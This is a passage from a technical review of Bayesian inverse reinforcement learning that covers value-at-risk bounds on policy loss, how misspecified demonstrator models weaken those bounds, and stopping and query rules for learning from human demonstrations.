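To see how far, let $\nu$ be the true 0.95-VaR, and assume for now that the samples are independent. Each sampled loss falls below $\nu$ with a probability of 0.95 (or less, if several rewards give exactly the loss $\nu$). The number of samples below $\nu$ is then binomial, with a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000\times 0.95\times 0.05}\approx 6.9$. The $k$-th loss is a valid upper bound on $\nu$ as long as fewer than $k$ samples fall below $\nu$. Brown and Niekum use the normal approximation to the binomial and get

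$$k = \Big\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12\Big\rceil,$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$ it is 1.645, so

$$k = \lceil 950 + 11.34 - 0.5\rceil = \lceil 960.84\rceil = 961.$$

The algorithm returns the 961st loss, which is the 40th largest. (Their formula is off by about one place, because it allows $k$ samples to fall below $\nu$ instead of $k-1$. By an exact binomial count, the 961st loss is a valid bound with probability 94.0% and the 962nd with probability 95.7%.)

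This calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution, but it does need enough samples. With 100 samples, the formula picks the 99th loss. With fewer than 59, even the largest loss is not a 95% confidence bound on the 0.95-VaR, because the probability that all the samples fall below $\nu$ is at least $0.95^{58}\approx 0.051$.

### What alpha and delta cover

The level $\alpha$ and the confidence $1-\delta$ are easy to confuse, particularly when both are 95%. The level $\alpha$ concerns uncertainty about the reward. When $\alpha = 0.95$, the loss is at most the true VaR with a posterior probability of at least 0.95. The error probability $\delta$ concerns only the sampling, and is the chance that an unlucky set of samples puts the returned figure below the true VaR.

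More computation reduces the sampling error. With a million samples, the algorithm would return the 950,358th loss, so the safety margin would shrink from 1.1% of the list to 0.04%. But up to 5% of the posterior would still have losses above the VaR, and the learner can't change that without new evidence about the reward.

If the posterior is right, we can combine the two probabilities by treating the true reward as one more draw from the posterior. Its loss is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 losses (1,000 sampled and one true). It exceeds the 961st sampled loss only if it ranks in the top 40, and the probability of that is 40/1,001, or about 4%.

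Much depends on that "if". Neither $\alpha$ nor $\delta$ allows for the possibility that the prior or the model of the demonstrator is wrong.

### Correlated samples

The samples come from a Markov chain in which each step starts where the previous one ended, so neighbouring rewards resemble each other, and so do their losses. A thousand such samples therefore contain less information than a thousand independent ones. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012) points out that an error estimate for a quantile has to account for this dependence, and that researchers almost always report such quantiles without estimating the simulation error.

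*Analyzing MCMC Output* (2019) gives the correction for large samples. The estimated quantile is approximately normal around the true one, with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2(\nu)}{N f(\nu)^2},\qquad \sigma^2(\nu) = \sum_{j=-\infty}^{\infty}\mathrm{Cov}\big(I(Z_1\le\nu),\,I(Z_{1+j}\le\nu)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the density of the losses, and $I(Z\le\nu)$ is 1 if the loss is at most $\nu$ and 0 otherwise. If the samples are independent, every term except $j = 0$ is zero, so $\sigma^2(\nu)$ is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, as in Brown and Niekum's formula. The other terms increase $\sigma^2(\nu)$ when the samples are positively correlated.

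Suppose the correlation between these indicators is 0.6 for neighbouring samples, $0.6^2$ for samples two steps apart, and so on. The sum is then four times as large, and the standard deviation of the number of samples below $\nu$ doubles from 6.9 to 13.8. The 961st loss would be a valid bound with about 78% probability instead of 95%. The learner would have to return roughly the 973rd loss to restore the intended confidence.

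Brown and Niekum reduce this correlation by thinning the chain. In the gridworlds they run it for 10,000 steps, discard the first 100 and keep every 20th sample after that, which leaves 495 samples. How much correlation remains depends on how fast the chain moves. With steps of 0.01 per pair of weights, a single weight probably changes by no more than 0.1 or 0.2 between retained samples. If the posterior is still broad after one demonstration, some correlation may well remain.

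A more serious failure occurs when the chain misses a region of rewards with substantial probability. The covariances still look fine, because the learner estimates them from the region the chain visited. Choosing a later loss from the list won't help if the list contains no losses from the bad rewards.

### Two bounds that use no posterior

Brown and Niekum needed something to compare their bound with, so they derived one from feature counts alone. Suppose that the demonstrator is optimal, with feature counts $\mu^*$. The loss of $\pi$ under the true weights is then

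$$w^\top d = \sum_i w_i d_i,\qquad d = \mu^* - \mu(\pi).$$

The learner doesn't know $w$, so it looks for the worst case among all weight vectors with $\lVert w\rVert_1 = 1$. No term can contribute more than its share of the weight times the largest difference, so

$$\sum_i w_i d_i \le \sum_i |w_i|\,|d_i| \le \max_i |d_i| = \lVert d\rVert_\infty.$$

The worst reward puts all its weight on the feature with the largest absolute difference, with the same sign as that difference. If $d = (3,-4,0)$, for example, the bound is 4, and the reward that attains it has a weight of −1 on the second feature. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had earlier used the Euclidean length of $d$, which is never smaller and is 5 in this example.

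The learner has to estimate $\mu^*$ by averaging over the demonstrated trajectories. The feature-count bound is guaranteed only if the demonstrator is optimal and this estimate is accurate. It also requires complete trajectories, whereas the VaR method can use isolated state-action pairs. Finally, the feature-count bound doesn't use what the demonstrator's choices reveal about the reward, so the worst-case reward may be one that the demonstrations have almost ruled out.

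The other comparison is with a bound that Umar Syed and Robert Schapire proved in 2008. Solved for the loss after $m$ demonstrations, it is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{3}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}},$$

where $k$ is now the number of features. This bound holds for certain algorithms that match the demonstrator's feature counts, whatever the true weights are. It depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their content, and halving it takes four times as many.

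### The gridworld tests

The main experiments use 200 random worlds of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell has one of eight terrain types, and the learner must infer how good each type is. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and sideways otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9, the task never ends, and the agent starts in one of nine cells spread across the grid. For each world, Brown and Niekum drew a random vector of true weights, found the optimal policy and used it to generate demonstrations of 100 steps each, working through the nine starting cells in turn. Because these demonstrations were perfect, they set $c$ to 100.

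Brown and Niekum call a bound accurate in a trial if it is above the true loss. When they evaluated the MAP policy, the feature-count bound was accurate in every trial and the VaR bounds in almost every trial. The VaR bounds were much tighter and came close to the true loss after only a few demonstrations.

They compared their method with Syed and Schapire's by evaluating policies from Abbeel and Ng's Projection algorithm, which the 2008 bound covers. The table gives averages over the 200 worlds. Its last row comes from the formula above, with the experiment's stated settings of $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

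| Bound on policy loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.9372 | 0.2532 | 0.1328 |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.1428 | 0.2937 | 0.1535 |
| Syed and Schapire, as published in the comparison | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |
| Syed and Schapire, recalculated | 101.9 | 45.6 | 34.0 |

The 0.95-VaR bound had an average accuracy of 0.98 and the 0.99-VaR bound an accuracy of 1. Brown and Niekum calculate that Syed and Schapire's formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the bound of 0.9372 that their method achieved with one demonstration.

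The published comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The formula gives 142.59 only with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.95$. At the stated settings, about 11,800 demonstrations would be enough to reach 0.9372.

That is still an enormous number, but Syed and Schapire's bound is a weak baseline here. No policy in these worlds can have a loss above 10, because the weights of two terrain types differ by at most 1 and a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 10. A bound of 10 therefore requires no demonstrations, and the 2008 formula does no better until the 104th. This trivial limit is a more informative baseline for the VaR bound, which fell to about a tenth of it after one demonstration and about a seventy-fifth after nine.

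The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because the posterior was close to right by design. The true weights came from the same uniform distribution that the learner used as its prior, and the perfect demonstrations suited a high value of $c$. The ranking argument therefore roughly predicts the accuracy. With 495 samples, the algorithm returns the 478th loss for the 0.95-VaR. The true loss should exceed it at most 18 times in 496, for an accuracy of at least 96.4%. For the 0.99-VaR, the algorithm returns the 494th loss, and the predicted accuracy is at least 99.6%. The reported accuracies fit these predictions. They are good evidence that the sampling works and that the correlation did little damage, but weak evidence about people whose preferences or mistakes don't fit the model.

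In another test, Brown and Niekum took the optimal policy for the true reward and made it choose a wrong action in up to 64 of the 81 states. After one demonstration, the accuracy of every bound except the 0.99-VaR fell as the number of wrong actions grew. After nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% even for policies that were wrong in more than three quarters of the states. The ranking argument does not cover this test, because Brown and Niekum used the true reward to make the policy bad. The argument applies only when whoever picks the policy knows no more about the true reward than the learner does.

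### Ranking three drivers

A bound can also help someone choose between existing policies, and for this purpose only the ranking it gives them matters. Brown and Niekum built a driving simulator in which a car moves faster than the surrounding traffic on a three-lane highway. The car can stay in its lane, change lanes, or leave the road on either side. The reward depends on six features, one for each of the five lanes (counting the two off-road strips) and one for whether the car is in a collision.

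The learner saw one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changed lanes at random but avoided collisions and stayed on the road. It then had to rank three policies. "Right-safe" avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, "on-road" changes lanes at random and ignores other cars, and "nasty" stays on the road and tries to hit them. These are the averages over 20 runs:

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | 0.95-VaR bound |
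|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| On-road | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Nasty | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The VaR bound ranked the three policies correctly, but the feature-count bound ranked the safe policy last, below the one that aims at other cars.

The reason is that the car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lane counts add up to 10. A demonstrator who wanders evenly over three lanes has a count of about 3.3 in each, while a driver who never leaves the right lane has a count of 10 there. The difference of 6.7 would be a large loss if the true reward depended only on the right lane. Such a reward is improbable because the demonstrator kept leaving that lane, but the feature-count bound doesn't account for how probable a reward is. Brown and Niekum say in their conference slides that state occupancies mislead the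 bound.

The VaR bounds for the right-safe and on-road policies are fairly close, at 0.85 and 1.09, although the right-safe policy never crashes and the on-road policy often does. After a single demonstration, many rewards that penalise collisions only mildly are still plausible. A safety engineer could use the bounds to rank the two policies but would struggle to decide from 1.09 alone that the on-road policy was unacceptable.

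### When the demonstrator model is wrong

The method's main weakness is its dependence on $c$. Brown and Niekum repeated the gridworld experiment with several values of $c$ and a demonstrator who took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The bound became tighter as $c$ increased. For values above 1 and up to 10, it was still highly accurate and was tighter than the feature-count bound. At $c = 50$, it often fell below the true loss.

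A value of 50 is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrations. Suppose a state has four actions, and one has a Q-value 0.1 below the best. A Boltzmann-rational person with $c = 50$ chooses the worse action $e^{-5}\approx 0.007$ times as often as the best one. The demonstrator in this experiment chose the best action 85% of the time, counting lucky random moves, and each of the others 5% of the time, a ratio of about 0.06. The learner therefore treats this mistake as nearly nine times rarer, relative to the best action, than it is. When the demonstrator makes this mistake, the learner shifts probability towards rewards under which the move was sensible.

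Two features of the method may make this worse. Because the weight vector has a fixed length, the learner can't compensate for a wrong $c$ by making all the rewards smaller. Brown and Niekum also delete repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because they found that frequent pairs could dominate the likelihood. If the demonstrator goes right nine times from a cell and left once by accident, each action counts once.

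Entropy offers no protection, because the learner computes it from the same posterior. In the example of the robot choosing between two cupboards, suppose the owner also acts at random 20% of the time, so she opens the correct cupboard in 90% of demonstrations. After seeing her open the left one once, a robot with the right model ($c = \ln 9\approx 2.2$) gives left a probability of 0.9. Its entropy is 0.47 bits, and the 0.95-VaR of "always left" is 1. A robot that assumes $c = 50$ gives the right cupboard a probability of about $2\times10^{-22}$, so its entropy is practically zero, as is its VaR at any practical level. But the owner opens the wrong cupboard in 10% of demonstrations, and the robot's loss is then 1.

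The robot can't tell whether a tight bound is justified or just results from a high $c$. Brown and Niekum knew which values of $c$ worked only because they could check against the true reward. They left tuning $c$ for a particular person to future work, and their slides list estimating the noise in human demonstrations as an open task.

A cautious user could choose a low $c$ and accept a looser bound. This helps if the person is noisier than expected, but people also make systematic mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested reward inference on simulated people with various biases and found that assuming Boltzmann rationality led to very poor inferences when the person had a different bias, as with a myopic driver, who looks only a short way ahead. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias gave much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann rationality, even when the assumed strength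 of the bias was wrong.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports a more optimistic result for small errors. In its simulations, small divergences between the assumed and actual human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, provided that certain conditions on the human model were likely to hold. That is reassuring for a learner that acts on its best estimate. But a VaR bound also depends on how much probability the posterior gives to unlikely rewards under which the policy's loss is high, and a posterior can have roughly the right centre and still be much too narrow.

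### From bounding the loss to reducing it

Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. In a small grid with white and red cells, one demonstration showed that red was worse than white but not by how much. The policy for the most likely reward treated red as only slightly worse. Starting from that policy, their program changed the action in one state at a time, always making the change that reduced the 0.99-VaR most, until no change reduced it further. The resulting policy avoided the red cells.

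A user who does this should draw a new set of samples before reporting the final bound. The confidence level $1-\delta$ assumes that the policy was fixed in advance, so it no longer applies after a search that favours policies that happen to do well on the rewards in the list.

Changing the policy one state at a time can also stop short of the best policy, and finding the policy with the lowest VaR is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) avoid the problem in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* with a method called BROIL. It maximises a weighted sum of the policy's expected return and its average return in the worst share of the posterior (the CVaR of the return), which can be solved efficiently as a linear program. In a test where neglected machines might cause rare but very expensive damage, the policy that maximised expected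 return alone never replaced parts. Policies that gave some weight to CVaR sometimes did, and gave up a little expected return for a much better worst case.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same objective to continuous states and actions and to environments whose transition probabilities the learner doesn't know. Trinh and colleagues keep the VaR bound, normalise it and use it to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the bound to decide which demonstration to request.

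### Later tests

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) applied the idea to Atari games. The learner inferred its reward from demonstrations and from judgements about which of two demonstrations was better. It then computed a 95%-confidence lower bound on each policy's return instead of an upper bound on its loss. In Seaquest, the bounds correctly separated two weak policies from two stronger ones, but a policy that did nothing and never scored a point also received a very high bound.

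This failure differs from the one with noisy demonstrations because here the learner was wrong about a kind of behaviour. The high lower bound means that the idle policy scored well under almost all the sampled rewards. More samples or a stricter $\alpha$ would have done little to correct an error that the samples shared. Someone who watched the policy for a minute would have noticed the problem, and the paper takes the result as a reason to keep a person involved.

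*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test, though it checks the posterior rather than the VaR bound itself. The paper compares three ways of computing a reward posterior in 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds. ValueWalk is a Markov chain sampler, while QVIRL (the paper's own method) and the older AVRIL fit an approximate distribution, which takes less computation. The test was whether the true reward for each state lay inside the posterior's 90% credible interval, the range that should contain it with probability 0.9. The interval contained the true reward in 88.8% of states for ValueWalk, 90.1% for QVIRL and 52.1% for AVRIL.

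AVRIL's posterior was much too narrow. In a separate 3 by 3 grid, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where the correct value was between 40 and 64. A posterior this narrow has very low entropy, and VaR bounds computed from it could be far too small, even if the learner had a perfect model of the demonstrator.

The good results for ValueWalk and QVIRL hold for a learner that knows the demonstrator's rationality parameter, as in Brown and Niekum's tests with perfect demonstrations. They also concern one state at a time. A policy's loss depends on the rewards of many states together, so its VaR depends on the tail of their joint distribution, where QVIRL seems weaker. Bajgar and colleagues used each method's posterior to find a policy with the highest average return in the worst 10% of cases. Returns were scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one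 100. When both policies were evaluated on ValueWalk's samples, ValueWalk's policy averaged 62.1 in those cases and QVIRL's 49.7. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tail of the posterior less faithfully than its mean.

They also tested wrong values of the rationality parameter, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They measured how much probability the learner gave to the truly best action, which tests what it learned, not whether any bound held. With little data, QVIRL did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less rational than she was. Overall, slightly underestimating her rationality did less harm than overestimating it, and underestimates also kept Brown and Niekum's bounds accurate.

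## Deciding when enough demonstrations have been given

Using a bound on policy loss as a stopping rule requires someone to decide how much loss is acceptable. In Trinh and colleagues' procedure, a person gives the robot one demonstration at a time. After each one, the robot updates its reward posterior, finds a policy for the most probable reward, and uses Brown and Niekum's method to compute an upper bound on the VaR of that policy's loss. It stops asking for demonstrations when the bound is at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$. The robot is meant to stop only when the posterior probability that the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ is at least $\alpha$, a condition Trinh and colleagues call demonstration sufficiency.

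If the prior and the model of the demonstrator are right, the posterior probability is correct no matter when the robot stops. But the bound also has a sampling error, and each check is another chance for that error to make the robot stop too early. Suppose the true VaR stays just above $\varepsilon$ for ten checks, and each time a fresh set of samples has a 5% chance of giving a bound that is too low. The robot then has a 40% chance of stopping too early. Drawing more samples reduces how far above $\varepsilon$ the VaR can plausibly be when this happens.

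### A threshold that people can interpret

A raw policy loss of 0.5 is negligible if the best policy collects 100 more reward than a careless one, but serious if it collects only 1 more. Even when the weight vector has a fixed length, the loss depends on the discount factor, the length of the task and how the designer measures the features, so the same threshold means different things in different tasks.

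Some tasks have a natural unit. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot learns where to put a vase on a table, and the user can set the threshold as a distance from the spot where the person would have put it. For other tasks, Trinh and colleagues divide the loss by the gap between the optimal policy and a policy that chooses every action with equal probability:

$$L_{\mathrm{norm}}(\pi,R) = \frac{V_R^*-V_R^\pi}{V_R^*-V_R^{\mathrm{rand}}}.$$

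This normalised loss is 0 for an optimal policy, 1 for a policy no better than random choice, and above 1 for one that is worse. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the numerator and denominator equally. Adding a constant to every policy's value also leaves the ratio unchanged, because the constant cancels from both differences. (If all policies are equally good, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined.)

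The earlier *Risk-Aware* paper suggested dividing by the optimal value $V_R^*$ alone. If the optimal policy has a value of 10, the learned policy 9 and the random policy 0, both formulas give a loss of 10%. If a bonus that the robot always receives raises all three values by 90, dividing by the optimal value gives 1%, while Trinh and colleagues' formula still gives 10%. Dividing by the optimal value fails when the rewards are penalties. With an optimal value of −10 and a learned value of −15, the result is −50%, which is below any positive threshold, so the robot would stop at once.

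Normalising also has a drawback, because it can hide how much is at stake. In belief 2 from the two-action problem, B's reward is 0, and A's is 1 with probability 0.96 and −100 with probability 0.04. The random policy's value is halfway between the values of the two actions, so the wrong action always has a normalised loss of 2, whether the raw loss is 1 or 100. The expected normalised loss is 0.08 for A and 1.92 for B, so a learner that minimised it would choose A, even though the expected raw loss is 4 for A and 0.96 for B.

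Trinh and colleagues use the normalised loss only to decide when to stop, but a user can still misread it. If random driving has a value of −990 and the best driving has a value of 10, a threshold of 0.1 allows a loss of 100. A user who knows how much a crash lowers the value should also check the raw loss.

### Improvement over an existing policy

Sometimes the robot already has a policy that works. It may have come with a default, or its owner may have trained it to do a related task safely. The owner then wants to know whether the new policy is better than the old one, and Trinh and colleagues offer a second criterion for this case, the percent improvement over the baseline:

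$$\frac{V_R^\pi-V_R^{\mathrm{base}}}{V_R^{\mathrm{base}}}.$$

The robot computes this figure for each sampled reward and stops when a lower bound on its 5th percentile exceeds the user's threshold. Trinh and colleagues recommend normalised loss when there is no baseline or when the user wants to limit the loss itself.

The two criteria can lead to very different decisions. If the baseline has a value of 10, the new policy 20 and the best policy 100, the improvement is 100%, but the new policy is still 80 below the best. If the baseline has a value of 90, no policy can improve on it by more than about 11%, so a robot with a threshold of 20% would keep asking for demonstrations indefinitely. The formula works only if the baseline's value is positive. Going from −20 to −10 is an improvement, but the formula gives −50%. Trinh and colleagues also state a general version that avoids this problem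 by letting the user divide by something other than the baseline's value.

### Simulations against two simpler rules

Trinh and colleagues tested their criteria in four simulated tasks. In a gridworld and a driving task, each demonstration was one state and the right action to take there. The other two tasks, Lavaworld and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft on a pad), had continuous states, and each demonstration was a whole trajectory.

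Trinh and colleagues compared the normalised-loss rule with two simpler rules that do not estimate the loss. The convergence rule stops when the MAP policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations (one to five). The validation rule sets some demonstrations aside at regular intervals and stops when the learned policy matches them exactly. For each of these two rules, they kept the two settings that best balanced accuracy against the number of demonstrations, so the comparison did not disadvantage the simpler rules.

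They measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is how often the robot is correct when it declares that it has enough demonstrations, and recall is how often it declares this when it does have enough. A score near 1 requires few false declarations and few missed ones.

With $\alpha = 0.95$ and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss rule had F1 scores near 1 in the gridworld and driving tasks. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations there than the validation rule, which can't learn from the demonstrations it sets aside. The convergence rule needed fewer demonstrations than the loss rule, by a median of 12%, but its F1 scores were much lower. A policy may stay the same just because several demonstrations in a row gave the same information.

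In the continuous tasks, the loss rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations than the convergence and validation rules. Trinh and colleagues think this is because many rewards fit the data in these tasks, so the most probable one keeps changing. The other two rules require one particular policy before stopping, while the loss rule can stop as soon as the current policy is good enough. The loss rule's F1 scores did not differ significantly from the validation rule's.

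Syed and Schapire's bound was again far too loose to use, as was an older one by Abbeel and Ng. Trinh and colleagues calculated that, at a threshold of 0.5, the first would require 146,166 demonstrations and the second 64,963.

The percent-improvement criterion did nearly as well as normalised loss. In the gridworld and driving tasks, its F1 score was 1.00 for a required improvement of 20%, 0.97 for 40% and 0.95 for 60%. The score fell at higher thresholds because the lower bound is conservative, so the robot more often failed to recognise that its policy was good enough. In the continuous tasks, the F1 score was 0.99 at all three thresholds, and the robot needed about six demonstrations.

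The demonstrations in these main tests were always optimal. In a smaller experiment, Trinh and colleagues included some suboptimal ones. The false positive rate, or how often the robot declares an insufficient set of demonstrations sufficient, stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Overall accuracy stayed above 95% until that share passed about 30%.

The number of demonstrations the robot requested showed no clear trend as the teacher's demonstrations became noisier. This is unsurprising if the robot assumes a fixed rationality parameter, since it then cannot infer that the teacher is less reliable than expected. The robot did request more demonstrations when the ones it had were optimal but either redundant or compatible with many different rewards.

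### Eleven people teach the robot

Trinh and colleagues recruited 11 people (seven men and four women, aged 18 to 55) from a university campus for their user study. Each participant completed six rounds in an online interface, one for each combination of three stopping rules and two tasks, without knowing which rule was in use. The loss rule used a threshold of 0.3 with $\alpha = 0.95$, and the other two rules used the middle of their tested settings.

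In the gridworld, participants saw a colour-coded reward function and had to guide the robot to the goal quickly while avoiding low-reward cells. In the driving task, they wrote their own reward function by weighting the three lanes, collisions and a dirt patch. They demonstrated one action at a time until the robot signalled that it had enough demonstrations. They then watched the learned policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched what they intended.

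| Task and measure | Normalised loss | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Gridworld: mean rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: mean rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The loss rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations than both alternatives in both tasks. Its average ratings were also the highest, but not by a statistically significant margin. With 11 participants, the study could have missed a real difference. It suggests that participants did a lot less work with the loss rule, with no sign that they got a worse policy.

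At the same threshold, participants gave over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers had. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose informative states, while the simulated demonstrations came from random ones. On average, 14% of the participants' gridworld demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal, even though they had written the driving rewards themselves. These shares are within the range that the robot tolerated in the noise experiment.

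Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rule stayed accurate with real people, but the figures they report from the study are ratings and numbers of demonstrations. A rating of 4 out of 5 can't show whether the policy's loss was within 0.3, so the evidence that the declarations were correct comes mostly from the simulations.

### Stopping when information no longer repays its cost

None of these experiments included a rule based on posterior entropy or information gain, which Trinh and colleagues list as future work. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, had already proposed one for a robot that learns from comparisons. The robot shows a person two trajectories, and the person picks the better one. Each query $q$ has a cost $c(q)$, which may stand for the time it takes to answer. The robot looks for the query with the highest net value,

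$$\max_q\,\big[\mathrm{IG}(q)-c(q)\big],$$

and stops asking when this maximum is negative.

Information gain here is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew their reward function. Two nearly identical trajectories therefore make a poor query, because the person would be guessing. The stopping rule can also be used after demonstrations. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) have the robot form its posterior from a few demonstrations and then refine it with comparisons. The rule determines when the comparisons end, but the number of demonstrations is fixed beforehand.

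Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that stopping at this point is optimal. A series of queries can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if the robot asked it now, and none would have a higher net value than the best query available. So if the best single query isn't worth its cost, no series of queries is either.

This argument works for a series of queries chosen in advance, but a robot can choose its second query after hearing the first reply. Suppose a cup belongs on one of eight equally likely shelves, four in the kitchen and four in the pantry. Asking which room it belongs in gains 1 bit. Asking which kitchen shelf it belongs on also gains only 1 bit, if the owner names a kitchen shelf at random whenever the cup belongs in the pantry. The same is true for the pantry shelves. If each query carries a penalty of 1.2 bits, the rule stops immediately, even though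 asking about the room and then about the shelves in that room would gain 3 bits for a total penalty of 2.4.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that information gain lacks diminishing returns of the kind needed when queries are chosen in response to earlier replies, so they no longer claim the 2019 paper's guarantee about choosing the best query one step at a time. They keep the stopping theorem, although it depends on the same missing property.

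Setting the cost is also difficult because it has to be in bits, and few people could say how many bits a minute of their time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users and found, for each, the cost at which the robot would stop just as its estimates of the reward weights stopped getting closer to the true ones. They then tried the average of these costs on 100 new simulated users, in four tasks that included driving and reaching with a robot arm. In every task, the robot stopped with a nearly optimal total of information minus cost.

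This calibration requires the true weights, so a designer can do it only in simulation. The reported success is measured in the rule's own units and doesn't show how well the robot would have performed when the rule stopped the queries. The study with human participants didn't test the stopping rule, because each person answered a fixed 15 queries chosen by information gain.

### What a user can expect from each rule

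The normalised-loss rule gives the user a probabilistic bound on how badly the robot will behave. If the rule is met with $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, there is a 95% probability that the robot's loss is at most 30% of a random policy's, provided that the robot's model is right and it works in the environment where it learned. The rule doesn't limit how long the teaching will take, and if the remaining loss depends on something the demonstrations can't reveal, the robot will keep asking for more of them indefinitely.

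The information rule limits the work instead. Suppose there are finitely many candidate rewards with entropy $H$, and each query costs $c$ bits. The robot asks only when it expects to gain at least $c$ bits, and the total expected gain can't exceed $H$, so the expected number of queries is at most $H/c$. But the user learns nothing about performance from the fact that the robot has stopped. Under belief 2, if queries cost 0.25 bits, the robot stops at once and chooses A, despite its expected loss of 4. (The loss rule would make the same mistake at $\alpha = 0.95$, but not at 0.99.)

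A feature that the robot can't avoid can easily cause the opposite error, asking too much. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a grid with such a feature to criticise uncertainty-based queries. Suppose a robot carries plates to a cupboard, and every route ends by crossing a metal strip in front of it. The robot can drive 6 metres over tile, at a penalty of 1 per metre, or 4 metres over carpet. Its owner has demonstrated the tile route several times. The robot now gives a probability of 0.98 to a carpet penalty of 3 per metre and 0.02 to a penalty of 1. For crossing the strip, it gives equal probability to every whole-number penalty from 1 to 8.

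The tile route has a penalty of 6 plus the strip's penalty. The carpet route has a penalty of either 12 or 4, plus the strip's penalty. Both routes cross the strip once, so it doesn't affect the loss. The robot chooses tile, and its loss is 0 with probability 0.98 and 2 with probability 0.02, for an expected loss of 0.04. Since the 0.95-VaR is zero, a robot using the loss rule with enough samples would stop here.

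The posterior entropy is still 3.14 bits, made up of 3 bits about the strip and 0.14 about the carpet. Suppose the robot deducts 0.2 bits from the information gained by each comparison, and the owner always answers correctly. The robot can show her two trajectories, one that crosses the strip an extra time and one that covers an extra 4.5 metres of tile. Her choice reveals whether the strip's penalty is above or below 4.5, which gains 1 bit before the deduction. Two more comparisons of this kind determine the penalty exactly.

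Under the information rule, the robot therefore asks three questions whose answers can't change the route. It then stops, because a question about the carpet would gain at most 0.14 bits. But only the carpet could still change the robot's choice, and it accounts for the entire EVPI of 0.04. The owner could lower the cost until the robot asked about the carpet too, but she would still have to answer the strip questions first.

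Knowing the strip's penalty would help if the robot later had to choose between this cupboard and one without a strip. A change of environment mattered in a study by Bıyık and colleagues, in which 15 people taught a robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. One system learned from five demonstrations, and another from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. When the block was closer to the robot in testing than in training, the arm that had learned only from demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal, because its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. The system that used comparisons had much less trouble.

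That study used fixed numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, and the robot chose its comparisons by an older criterion, not information gain, so the result is not evidence for the information rule. It does show why an owner who expects to move the robot to a new environment might want to teach it more than its loss in the current one would justify.

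## Choosing demonstrations by policy entropy or by value-at-risk

A robot that needs another demonstration must also choose which state to ask about. It can put itself, or a simulated copy, in that state and ask a person for the right action or for a whole trajectory starting there. Some states are much more useful to ask about than others, so researchers have devised rules that score every state, and the robot asks about the one with the highest score. Policy entropy and action entropy score a state by the robot's uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do in it. ActiveVaR scores it by the value-at-risk (VaR) of the robot's own policy loss.

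### Policy entropy

In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) were the first to let an inverse reinforcement learner choose its own queries. They had two reasons for not using the uncertainty in the reward posterior directly. The posterior is a distribution over whole reward functions, so its spread can't distinguish one state from another. And if a state has only one action, every reward function leads to the same behaviour there, so a demonstration would reveal nothing about the reward, however uncertain the learner is.

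Their rule uses action probabilities instead. For each reward sampled from the posterior, the robot computes the probability that the demonstrator would take action $a$ in state $s$. It sorts these probabilities into $K$ equal bins between 0 and 1. If $\mu_{s,a}(k)$ is the share of samples in bin $k$, the score of the state is the entropy of these shares, averaged over the actions:

$$\bar H(s) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_{s,a}(k)\log\mu_{s,a}(k).$$

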